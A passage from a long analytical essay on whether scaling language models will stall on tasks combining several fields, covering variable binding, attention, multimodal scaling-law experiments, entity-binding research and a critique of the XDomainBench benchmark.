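5. Scaling therefore stalls on tasks that combine fields, however good the model becomes within each one.

Diminishing returns are evidence for a floor, although nobody knows where it is. The argument hardly needs one, since a model that knew chemistry and law perfectly might still be unable to combine them. A more serious problem for the argument is that developers do not train on one field at a time. A history of the plague covers medicine, trade and religion, so ordinary text already contains many combinations of fields, and the training loss includes them.

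It is hard to deny that some tasks combine fields. Designing a cochlear implant takes acoustics, electronics, surgery and the physiology of hearing. How much valuable work is like this is an empirical question, and so is the scarcity of examples. The growth in combinations is just arithmetic:

| Fields | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 |

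These figures understate the problem, because people combine individual ideas, not whole fields. If each of 20 fields contains 1,000 ideas, there are 190 million pairs of ideas from different fields and about 4.8 quadrillion groups of four. A training set of 18 trillion tokens would have one token for every 270 of those groups. Most combinations are worthless, such as lute tuning with milk pasteurization, and people mostly write about the ones that lead somewhere. But useful combinations that nobody has noticed are by definition missing from the text, and people would want an AI scientist to find them.

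The argument depends mainly on its premise about the architecture, because a huge number of combinations is only a problem for a system that has to learn each one separately. A hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns make 10,000 phrases, but a learner who has the rule for combining them needs only the 200 words. Greff and colleagues cite a point by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". If transformers learn a general way of joining items, the third premise does little to weaken the case for scaling.

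A general rule would not make every combination predictable, though. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down some cholesterol drugs, which raises their level in the blood. Someone who knows what the juice does to the enzyme and what the enzyme does to the drugs can work out the interaction without having seen an example. But if nobody knows of a mechanism linking two substances, someone has to run the experiment, whatever the model's architecture.

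The premise about the architecture is also ambiguous. It could mean that a transformer cannot join items in the required way, or that it can but doesn't learn to during training. Only the first reading implies that a new architecture is needed. On the second, different data or a different training method might be enough, and many defenders of scaling could accept that.

### Whether attention already binds

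A few months after GPT-3 appeared, Greff and colleagues blamed a failure to bind for most of the ways neural networks generalized worse than people. One of their examples is a program trained to play the video game Breakout that failed when someone moved the paddle slightly. They argue that an ordinary network's architecture and weights largely determine how information flows through it, and that because both are fixed once training ends, the network can't reroute information to suit each input. They would rather build better binding into neural networks than attach a separate system of symbols.

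They survey several methods. One of them, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, is simple enough to work through. In a stripped-down version, red is the pair of numbers (1, 0) and green is (0, 1), while apple is (1, 0) and pear is (0, 1). Adding up the colours and the shapes loses the pairing. Multiplying each object's colour numbers by its shape numbers, and only then adding up the objects, preserves it:

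| | Red apple and green pear | Green apple and red pear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the colours | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum of the shapes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red × apple | 1 | 0 |
| Red × pear | 0 | 1 |
| Green × apple | 0 | 1 |
| Green × pear | 1 | 0 |

To find the colour of the apple, the network reads the two entries for apple. The same multiplication works for a purple banana that the network has never encountered, as long as it has numbers for purple and banana.

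Attention does a related job. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one token's query matches the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. If "apple" gives "red" a score of 4 and "green" a score of 1, the weights are proportional to e⁴ and e¹, or 95 and 5 per cent, and the representation of "apple" takes in mostly the value for "red". If the next sentence mentions a green apple, the same parameters produce different scores and connect "apple" to "green" instead.

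Greff and colleagues say ordinary networks lack this rerouting, but they acknowledge that self-attention provides it, calling it "a kind of soft variable binding". Because the binding is soft, scores of 2 and 1 would give weights of 73 and 27 per cent, and the apple would come out partly green. They also warn that some forms of attention may not handle several different relations well, although running several attention operations side by side, as transformers do, may help.

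So the architecture premise is false if it means that a transformer has no joining operation at all. But training may still fail to produce queries and keys that select the right items to join in unfamiliar combinations. Greff and colleagues expect relations to be learnable, given the right mechanisms. In their account, children learn a general relation by repeatedly encountering it between different things, which is far less demanding than encountering every possible pair.

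The argument also draws on a 1971 experiment in which Murray Sidman studied a boy who could match spoken words to pictures but could not read. After learning to match spoken words to written ones, the boy could also match the written words to the pictures without being taught to. If learning always worked this way, connecting twenty kinds of representation would take 19 links to a common one instead of 190 links between pairs. However, this saving applies to translating between representations, and solving a problem that spans four fields takes more than translation.

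Most of the failures that Greff and colleagues cite come from networks that were tiny by today's standards. Language models now write long computer-checked proofs, and a checker would reject a proof in which a variable stood for the wrong thing. This is good evidence that models can bind variables in formal text, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with pictures or notice useful connections between two fields.

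### Different structures for different jobs

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes the strongest demand for a new architecture. Seol, an independent researcher, directed language models to draft the manuscript. The argument starts from brain anatomy. The part of the cortex that first receives visual signals has a dense fourth layer, which suits spatial detail, while an area that tracks motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. But AI developers cut text, images and sound into tokens and send them all through the same kind of transformer. Seol thinks they settled on this largely because graphics chips are good at multiplying big matrices, and then mistook a convenient choice for a discovery about intelligence.

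Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure that links items, places and events into memories. Attention retrieves information by similarity, and Seol cites a proof that it is mathematically equivalent to a step in a modern Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory. In Seol's account, a transformer lacks a gate that selects what to act on, a working memory that protects a few items from interference, and a circuit for multisensory binding. This circuit would use place, timing and reliability to infer whether a sight and a sound come from the same event. Seol proposes a network of structurally different modules that communicate through a common interface, with a transformer as the memory for events and relations.

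The comparison weakens the argument about fields, because if attention is good at binding relations, it already does most of what is supposedly missing. An idea from chemistry and an idea from law both reach a language model as text, so there are no separate maps of sight and sound to line up. Seol's remaining objection is mainly about control, meaning what to retrieve, keep and ignore.

Some memory research supports treating control as a separate function. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, psychologists recall expecting that people would need the "central executive", the part of their model that directs attention, to remember which colour went with which shape. Yet a demanding second task disrupted memory for the pairings no more than memory for the colours or shapes alone. But AI researchers have already built networks around a controlled memory. One of them,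 the LSTM, has gates that control what its memory keeps, and transformers overtook it. Hybrid models such as Solar Open 2 are closer to what Seol recommends.

Seol is unimpressed by mixture-of-experts models because all the experts have the same structure, and calls the technique "clone partitioning". Mixture-of-experts may well count as a new architecture by the test used earlier, which is whether a change alters the slope of the scaling curve. Seol's test is whether a component performs a different kind of computation, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

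They also lead to different ideas of a limit. Seol defines a "scaling asymptote" as the point where a closer statistical approximation no longer shows which structure a function needs, and says explicitly that this is not the point where larger models stop improving. Loss could keep falling forever under this definition, so Seol is not predicting saturation in the usual sense.

Seol's claim that built-in structure saves data and compute is much easier to test. The proposed test, which nobody has run yet, would compare a five-module prototype with an ordinary transformer. Seol's own example from computer vision suggests that the prototype might need less training, but that an ordinary transformer could still match it with enough data and compute. The original vision transformer matched convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, but only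 after very large-scale pretraining.

The anatomy could also be read as support for a single architecture. Seol cites research on columns and circuits that recur throughout the cortex, and a review that describes the cortex's organization as "themes and variations". Seol stresses the variations, but someone who favours a single architecture could point out that tissue built on one basic plan handles sight, hearing, language and planning with modest adjustments. Brains do have parts outside the cortex that are built very differently, including the basal ganglia, which Seol uses as the model for the gate. But brains also evolved under pressure to save energy, so a structure they use may be efficient without being necessary.

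### Blaming the training instead

Tan (2026), in *The Topology of Multimodal Fusion*, makes a related complaint about models that combine text and images, but mostly blames how developers train them. Tan's targets include CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021 that turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another. Training makes the lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. Tan calls this "contact topology", because the two kinds of input meet only at an interface. The alternative, "overlap topology", would be a shared representation that nobody could split into a picture part and a text part.

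A training objective can fail to reward binding. Suppose CLIP has to match a picture of a red apple and a green pear with the right caption, and the wrong captions are about ships, dogs and weddings. CLIP can choose correctly by detecting something red, something green, an apple and a pear. It would have to learn which colour belongs to which fruit only if the wrong captions included one such as "a green apple and a red pear". Such captions can be added to the training data without changing the architecture.

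Later systems put text and image tokens into one sequence, where attention can mix them freely. Tan objects that each token can still be traced to its source. That objection seems weak, because knowing where a token came from does not show that its content has stayed separate. After a single layer of attention, an image patch's token may carry plenty of information from the caption.

Tan's point about training is more persuasive. Diffusion models, which generate images by refining noise in steps, pass through intermediate states in which Tan thinks different kinds of information are thoroughly entangled. Training then pushes the models toward a clean picture. Tan concludes that "the limitation is in the loss function, not the representational capacity", and suggests that progress may not require an entirely new architecture. If Tan is right, scaling could stall under today's training objectives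 and resume under others, much as reinforcement learning improved models whose pretraining had hardly changed.

Tan's theory is a conjecture that draws on Wittgenstein, Chinese craft traditions and the geometry of fibre bundles. It comes with proposed experiments and conditions under which it should be abandoned. Tan concedes that DeepMind's AlphaFold2 is an awkward case, because it succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that once looked insurmountable, with fully separable representations. An essay from The Gradient goes further than Tan and rejects combining different kinds of input into a "patchwork AGI". It proposes starting with a system that acts in the world and letting the separate senses emerge from that. This objection applies to Seol's modules as much as to today's models.

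### Intelligence as a collection of specialists

There may be no general method of joining fields. In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, the forum writer DragonGod contrasts two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that a single, undivided method works well on most real-world problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that general intelligence consists of many narrow optimizers and whatever selects, creates and coordinates them.

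The two views imply very different returns to scaling. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting one field also gets better at many others. If it is an ensemble, getting better at chemistry helps little with law, and the system has to learn each field separately. DragonGod expects returns to diminish much faster in that case, so that very high intelligence might not be worth the resources it requires.

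DragonGod leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence about the brain. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognize objects, and a much rarer condition impairs object recognition but spares face recognition. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces, a narrowing that a fully general face recognizer should not show.

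The other argument comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, there are eight sequences of three bits, and any rule that predicts the third bit from the first two is right on exactly four of them. But some sequences are more common than others in the real world, and a method can do well by exploiting such regularities. DragonGod accepts this and asks how much regularity there is, which the theorems don't establish.

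Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, use the same theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) to argue that generality is the wrong goal. They say that human intelligence only looks general because people can't see their own blind spots, and that even the best human chess player is bad at chess compared with a computer. Because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each, they would rather measure how quickly a system learns something new and important. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had objected that brains can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited amounts of these. They are right about that, but the theorem is a poor guide to a model that has to cover twenty related fields instead of every task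 imaginable.

A commenter on DragonGod's post found a gap that matters more for scaling. Besides a single method and a fixed set of specialists, there could be a system that creates specialists as needed, and improving how it creates them would help in every field. DragonGod replied that this was the intended kind of ensemble, but that such improvements would mostly speed up learning in a new field, without raising accuracy in all the old ones. Faster learning is still a kind of general progress. Pretraining plausibly works this way, since one training procedure produces skill in translation, programming and law.

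DragonGod also mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. A region that looks built for one job can evidently learn another, which weakens both the argument from the brain and Seol's argument from anatomy.

Another commenter asked why an AI could not simply learn all the fields. Learning twenty fields separately costs roughly twenty times as much as learning one, which is expensive, but the cost grows only in proportion to the number of fields. Only the number of combinations explodes, so the ensemble hypothesis is a problem for scaling mainly if the part that coordinates the specialists cannot generalize.

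### Joining done outside the network

All these versions of the argument assume that the joining has to happen inside one network. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that a transformer with 70 billion parameters can't turn itself into a decision tree, even when a tree would suit the problem better. That is true, but the transformer can write a program that builds a decision tree, run it and read the result. An agent can also look up a paper in each of two fields and put both into its context, where attention can connect them. A team of agents can divide the work, with one reading about the drug, another about the disease, and a third comparing their notes.

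This answers the argument only in part. Tools and teams take over much of the remembering and searching, but the agent that compares the notes still has to work out how they fit together, so some binding remains inside the network. The software around a model can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Critics could fairly say that a model with a notebook, a search engine and a proof checker is already a system of different parts, and so closer to Seol's proposal than to the slogan. A defender of scaling could answer that the network in the middle is still a transformer, and that nobody had to design a new architecture.

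Brute force can check some of the combinations. If asking a model whether two ideas have a useful connection cost one cent, checking all 190 million pairs in the example above would cost $1.9 million, which a large company could easily afford. Checking every group of four at the same price would cost about $48 trillion, so an agent would need some sense of which groups are worth trying and would also have to recognize the good ones.

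## Experiments on combining domains in one model

If a transformer can combine what it learns in different domains, training one network on many domains should help it perform new tasks, or at least learn them faster. DeepMind ran an early large test of this in 2022 with Gato, the system that prompted de Freitas to announce that the game was over.

### Gato and its successors

Gato was a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, a size DeepMind chose so that the model could control a robot in real time. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind turned every word, image patch, joint angle and button press into entries in one long sequence, and the network learned to predict the next entry. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

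For most of the control tasks, Gato learned by imitating recordings of the experts, which were other AI agents that DeepMind had already trained. The scores therefore show that one set of parameters can hold hundreds of skills, but not that any skill helped with another.

DeepMind tested that separately by holding out four control tasks and then training Gato briefly on demonstrations of each. It did the same with a network trained only on data from the same domain, one trained only on text and images, and one with no earlier training. On two simulated control tasks, earlier training on control data helped, while text and images did little. On the Atari game Boxing, the network with no earlier training did better than the pretrained ones, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. In another test, with a real robot and unfamiliar block shapes, Gato succeeded about half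 the time, almost exactly as often as a model trained on stacking alone.

So Gato gained from related tasks and hardly at all from distant ones. This counts against the hope that one network would combine its domains by itself, but Gato was tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about what larger networks can do.

Later agents did better by starting with more relevant training. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a DeepMind agent that learned a new robot task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then practised it to generate more training data for itself. The paper reports that this improved transfer between tasks, but all of those tasks were robot manipulation. The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) covers manipulation, navigation, video games and computer interfaces, and started from a model already trained on huge amounts of text and images. It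 picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83 per cent of the time, beating a specialist trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's state. Much of this advantage may come from the starting model rather than from combining the four kinds of control.

### Competition and synergy between kinds of data

Gato's designers had no formula for how much one domain should help another. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, supplied one after more than 250 training runs. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech and molecules written as strings of symbols. Their formula for a model trained half on one kind and half on another is:

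joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, because each contains some information about the other. The last two terms measure how much they interfere with each other when they share a network of limited size and a limited training run. If this interference is larger than C, the two kinds of data compete and two separate models would do better, while if C is larger, there is synergy. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C equals the interference the competition barrier.

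With invented values of 0.10 for C, 30 for A, 0.3 for α and a fixed data cost of 0.04, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Cost of sharing | Joint loss compared with separate models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 0.159 | 0.059 higher |
| 1 billion | 0.100 | equal |
| 10 billion | 0.070 | 0.030 lower |

For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This is the best evidence that size turns competition into synergy, because the formula had been fitted only to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters. But they checked only one pair at that scale. The formula also assumes that the penalty for sharing a model shrinks with size, so it implies that any pair with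 a positive C eventually becomes synergistic, possibly at a size nobody can afford to train.

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models, with up to 8.3 billion parameters, on text, images and sound. Their formula separates two ways that other data can affect the target: it can change how many of a model's parameters are effectively available for the target, and it can make each token of the target more or less useful.

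The first effect was harmful for all three. The table shows it for a model trained on a mixture with only 10 per cent target data. The last column, calculated from their fitted exponents, shows how much the effect increases the part of the loss due to limited size.

| Target | Parameters effectively available | Increase in the size term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 66 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Images | 47 per cent | 47 per cent |
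| Sound | 19 per cent | 71 per cent |

These percentages stay the same as models grow, but the size term shrinks, so ten times the parameters would roughly halve the damage to sound. The second effect varied between domains. Text and images each made the other's tokens less useful, images did even more harm to sound, and sound had no reliable effect on either. They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. With their exponents, this loss increases the data term for text by less than 2 per cent.

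A negative coefficient in this formula stays negative at every model size, so the harm can shrink but can't become a benefit. The 2023 formula does allow harm to become a benefit as models grow. The experiments don't show which formula is right, because the largest of the new models was well below the size at which speech and text crossed the barrier. The overall figure for images also combines opposite effects on two tasks. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the tasks, text helped models describe images but hurt their ability to generate them.

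Other 2026 experiments found less interference. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with about as many tokens of visual data. Adding raw video left text prediction as good or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. They attribute the decline to captions being a different kind of writing, not to the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched runs with and without visual content and found that the scaling law for text hardly changed. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks also stayed close, with small gains from images in coding and common sense.

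Network design may explain part of the disagreement. By default, Tong and colleagues send text and image tokens through separate feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token by itself. When they used a mixture-of-experts model instead, many experts specialized in text or images without being assigned to either. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such separation in their mixture-of-experts model, and suspect that sharing experts causes the interference. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best arrangement keeps separate feed-forward layers for text and images but shares attention, which combines information across tokens. This gives limited support to people who want specialized parts.

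Even a large structural difference can have almost no effect on the slope of the scaling curve. In an "early-fusion" model, images enter the main network almost raw, whereas a "late-fusion" model first passes them through a separate vision network. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) gives exponents of −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10.7 per cent in both. Early fusion did better in small models, and the two converged in large ones. By the test of whether a change alters the scaling curve, these are the same architecture. However, this comparison isn't a fair test of Seol's proposal, because the separate vision network in late-fusion models is usually another transformer.

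The clearest benefit was to image generation, which Tong and colleagues found improved with more training text at every budget they tried. At answering questions about pictures, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion of ordinary text, video or captions beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. This is much stronger transfer than Gato showed, since the losing model had five times as much practice at the task. Some of the models' ability to connect words and pictures came from their image encoder, though, which other researchers had already trained on captioned pictures.

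All of these results are averages, which can hide a failure on answers that require two inputs at once.

### When neither input is enough

*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) isolated that kind of answer. In its cleanest experiment, a network receives images of four written digits and recordings of four spoken ones. It has to report the first written digit, the second spoken digit, the third digit, which is the same in both, and the last digit of the sum of the fourth pair. If the fourth pair is a written 7 and a spoken 5, the final answer is 2. Knowing only the 7 leaves all ten answers equally likely.

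They kept the total number of pictures and recordings fixed and varied how many came as pairs. Unpaired examples helped with the first three answers but never with the sum. Pairs helped with the sum only when the network saw at least about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. Otherwise, the loss on the sum stayed at the level of guessing. Mixing pairs in throughout training lowered the loss on the sum by 0.60, but saving them all for the end lowered it by only 0.15. When all the pairs came first, the network learned to add and then forgot how.

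A second experiment used a published set of questions that compare two photographs with a sentence, where neither is enough alone to answer. A pretrained transformer with 210 million parameters typically needed about 2,550 pairs to perform better than chance, and some runs never did.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the binding argument directly, and the flat stretch supports the argument. A company could easily mistake that stretch for a ceiling. But part of the result is true by construction, because no one could learn from separate sets of pictures and recordings that the task is to add the fourth digits. Someone can, however, work out the grapefruit interaction from facts learned separately. Ma and Narayanan tested whether a network can discover an unknown rule without examples, which people can't do either. Their thresholds are also low. A few thousand pairs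 is tiny compared with a modern training set, although a separate threshold for every combination of fields would be a serious problem.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has a better test of whether knowledge transfers from one task to another. The researchers trained models with 2.3 billion parameters on computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, and left one concept out of one task. For instance, they might train a model to answer questions about yellow objects but never to draw one, then test whether it could draw something yellow.

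Colours and shapes did not transfer between answering questions and drawing in either direction, and the models did no better than ones that had never been trained on the concept. Size, number and spatial relations transferred at least partly from answering questions to drawing. Only number transferred from drawing to answering questions, and only slightly.

However, when the researchers then gave the models examples of the missing colour or shape, those that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than those that had not. The models that had drawn it had the knowledge in some form but lacked a connection from it to the new task. That fits the milder version of the binding argument, which says that a transformer can join things but often doesn't learn to. A few thousand training steps were enough to supply the connection. The concept-removal test used only one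 model size, so it is unknown whether a model a hundred times larger would need those steps.

### How language models keep track of who is where

A language model can connect items within a text even if they did not appear together in its training data. For example, given "Ana lives in Lima. Tom lives in Oslo," a model has to match each name to the right city to answer where Ana lives. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model does this by attaching an abstract tag to each item. Ana and Lima get one tag, Tom and Oslo get another, and a question about Ana retrieves the city with Ana's tag.

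They tested this by changing the numbers inside the network as it ran. When they swapped the internal representations of the two cities, the model still gave Lima for Ana, so it was not simply picking the first city in the list. They could also alter the tags without changing the names or cities, which let them check that the tag decides the answer. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the two families they examined.

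The tags don't depend on what is being tagged, so a model can join Ana to Lima without any earlier text about them. An ordinary transformer learned this general rule for joining from ordinary text, and rules of this kind make the explosion of combinations much less of a problem.

The rule has weaknesses. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks of this type. The models partly rely on an item's position in the list, which works well near the beginning and the end but becomes blurred in the middle. This blurring resembles the "soft" binding that Greff and colleagues warned about, but the models have also learned to compensate for it with two sharper signals. One finds the city through the name attached to it, and the other points directly to the city.

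The tags can't show that two things are related when the text never mentions them together. The hard part for Swanson was seeing that fish oil mattered for Raynaud's syndrome, not remembering which paper was about fish oil.

### Mixed-up shapes in pictures

Models have had the most trouble with binding in vision. Campbell and colleagues (2024) gave leading vision-language models, including GPT-4o, tasks that psychologists use on people. A single red object among green ones is easy to find, however many there are, because its color alone identifies it. Finding a red L among red Ts and green Ls is harder, because other objects share the target's color or shape. The models got worse at this second kind of search as the number of objects grew. They also miscounted when there were more than a handful of objects, but did better when the objects looked different from each other.

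In a further task, the models had to describe scenes. Their errors depended partly on how crowded the scene was, but were also more common when objects shared features in ways that made it easy to mix up which feature belonged to which object. For example, a model shown a green circle, a green square and a red square could easily report a red circle that isn't there.

People make the same mistakes when they see a picture for only a fraction of a second. With more time, they look at objects one by one and the mistakes mostly disappear. Campbell and colleagues therefore trace the errors to representations that reuse the same features for many objects. This reuse also lets a system recognize a purple banana the first time it sees one. If that explanation is right, the remedy is to process objects one at a time, and a reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of an image may be able to do that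 without a new architecture.

How far the newest models have overcome the problem is less certain. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* reports errors in vision transformers, but these don't settle the question, because a vision network tested by itself can't look at an image again as a complete reasoning system can. Repeating the 2024 search and counting tasks on each year's best models would take little effort and show whether the number of objects a model can handle grows with scale or stays near the same limit.

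### Whether separate models converge

More optimistic evidence suggests that joining text and images may get easier by itself. Under the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), networks trained on different data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways because the same world produced all the data.

Their measure uses about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, it lists the ten others that a vision model treats as most similar, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model treats as most similar. It then counts how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, although they had never been trained on an image.

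The highest agreement was only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. Some similarity measures also rise merely because a network is wider or deeper, which could produce part of a trend with scale. The captions also describe what is in the pictures, so agreement would probably be lower for things that people rarely put into words, such as the exact texture of bark.

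*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Adding text improved image generation even when the model got no description of what to draw, which the researchers take as support. But in another of their experiments, the text that helped images most, more than real web pages, was single letters repeated a few times, such as "aaa bbb". That text contains no information about the visual world, so some of the benefit must have another cause. The models that could recognize yellow but not draw it are a further problem for the hypothesis. Two representations can have a similar layout without the network being able to get from one to the other.

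Convergence would at most make binding easier, because representations that agree would still have to be connected before information could pass between them.

### XDomainBench

So far "domain" has mostly meant a kind of input. In *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it means a field of science, which is closer to what critics of scaling have in mind. The benchmark has 8,598 conversations drawn from 20 fields, with one to four fields and an average of about six questions per conversation. Language models wrote the questions, other models checked them, and people reviewed the results. The tested models had to answer without searching or using tools.

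Scores fall as fields are added. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which some of the 14 models got enough questions right, for problems with a fixed answer.

| Model | One field | Two | Three | Four | Fall from one to four, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 89.6 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.6 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 25.2 |
| Claude-4.5 Sonnet | 48.5 | 31.3 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
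| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude-4.5 Haiku | 41.8 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.8 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.3 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 1.4 |

Gong and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that a question involving several fields is harder in itself. To measure this, they take only the first question of each conversation, before any mistake can have spread, and compare the score with the average for the same fields tested one at a time. The score is already lower on these first questions, and the gap grows with the number of fields.

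The other cause lies in the conversation itself. A wrong answer to the second question stays in the history and can lead to a wrong answer to the fifth, which Gong and colleagues call error accumulation. A model may also suddenly lose track of the conversation or draw on the wrong field, for instance by treating a question about cost as one about chemistry. Performance collapsed more often when the difficulty of the questions jumped around than when it stayed steady. Gong and colleagues call this a diagnosis, not proof of causation.

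The fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with binding. Suppose a model knows what it needs from any one field 80 per cent of the time. Even if it combines what it knows perfectly, it will correctly answer only 64 per cent of questions that require two fields and 41 per cent of those that require four. Comparing these scores with the single-field average would make the whole loss look like an effect of combining fields. A model that knew each part 95 per cent of the time would still get 81 per cent with four fields. Better knowledge alone should therefore make the fall smaller in stronger models, and it would be a bad sign for scaling if the fall didn't shrink.

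That bad sign seems to be present. The models with the best single-field scores had the largest drops, and Gong and colleagues' full results show no consistent improvement with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, scores fell by 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.7 at 14 billion and 3.5 at 72 billion. Claude Sonnet's score fell six times as far as the smaller Haiku's. Gong and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is insufficient and that models need architectures built for combining fields.

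I don't think the benchmark can support that conclusion, because it doesn't seem to measure how strong the models are. Mixtral, a model from 2023, scored far above GPT-5.2, and the tiny Gemma-2-2B beat GPT-5-mini on one field by 30.6 to 25.2. A likely reason is the scoring, which counts how many words of the reference answer appear in the model's reply. If the reference is "lowers viscosity", a model that writes "makes the blood thinner" gets no credit. When Gong and colleagues had another model judge the meaning instead, average accuracy still fell, from 37.1 to 26.8 per cent. That makes the fall credible, but they report this check only as an average, so it can't confirm how the models rank.

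The pattern of the decline is also odd for a theory based on combinatorial explosion. Among the six models that Gong and colleagues class as large, average success drops from 38.7 to 28.1 per cent when a second field is added, then barely changes, reaching 27.1 per cent with four. On open-ended problems, GPT-5.2 did better with four fields (35.3 per cent) than with one (29.6 per cent). The researchers describe a decline that gets steeper as fields are added, which is true of the large models' average word count but not of their rate of successful conversations.

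They credit the high scores of Qwen3-Next and Mixtral to the mixture-of-experts design. But Khandelwal and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts model too, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed here as an ordinary large model, scored 36.6 on one field. Qwen3-Next also had the steepest fall.

Finally, the combined fields are close together, because Gong and colleagues chose fields with similar questions to make the conversations realistic. The drop might be larger between distant sciences, or it might be smaller because they are harder to confuse. The newest models tested also date from 2025. Whether the drop shrinks as models get stronger will decide the binding argument, and XDomainBench is a good test of this but doesn't yet give a reliable answer.

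### What the proofs of 2026 could show

Mathematics is a harder test, since a new proof sometimes depends on a link between fields that nobody had made. Two of the year's AI results are obvious candidates for this kind of proof: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which produced exotic four-dimensional spheres.

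Number theory and topology have long had famous links to physics. In 1972, the physicist Freeman Dyson recognized that a formula Hugh Montgomery had found for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function also described the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. In the 1980s, Simon Donaldson used equations from particle physics to show that four-dimensional spaces behave unlike those of any other dimension. These links between distant fields are now in textbooks, so a model that combined number theory with random matrices, or topology with gauge theory, would be following connections that people had already made.

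A computer check of a proof shows that every step follows from the ones before, but not where the main idea came from or whether the model or a person working with it suggested the connection. So the two results are strong evidence that models can keep a very large structure of definitions and steps consistent, which is binding in the sense of variables and roles. They would be evidence that models can connect distant fields only if specialists traced the key steps to two literatures that had not cited each other before.

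## Signs that separate saturation from continued gains

Critics and defenders of scaling can usually both explain a result once they know it, as they did with reasoning models. A measurement helps settle the dispute only if the two sides would have predicted different outcomes beforehand. The table lists six such measurements. A model family could saturate on one and keep improving on another.

| Sign | If scaling has saturated | If gains continue | Reading in December 2026 | How it could mislead |
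| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of loss against compute, on fixed unseen text | Loss barely moves although compute rises a lot | Each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the loss above the floor | Loss fell at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither published the compute behind each model | Nobody knows the floor, and training text can drift towards the kind used in the test |
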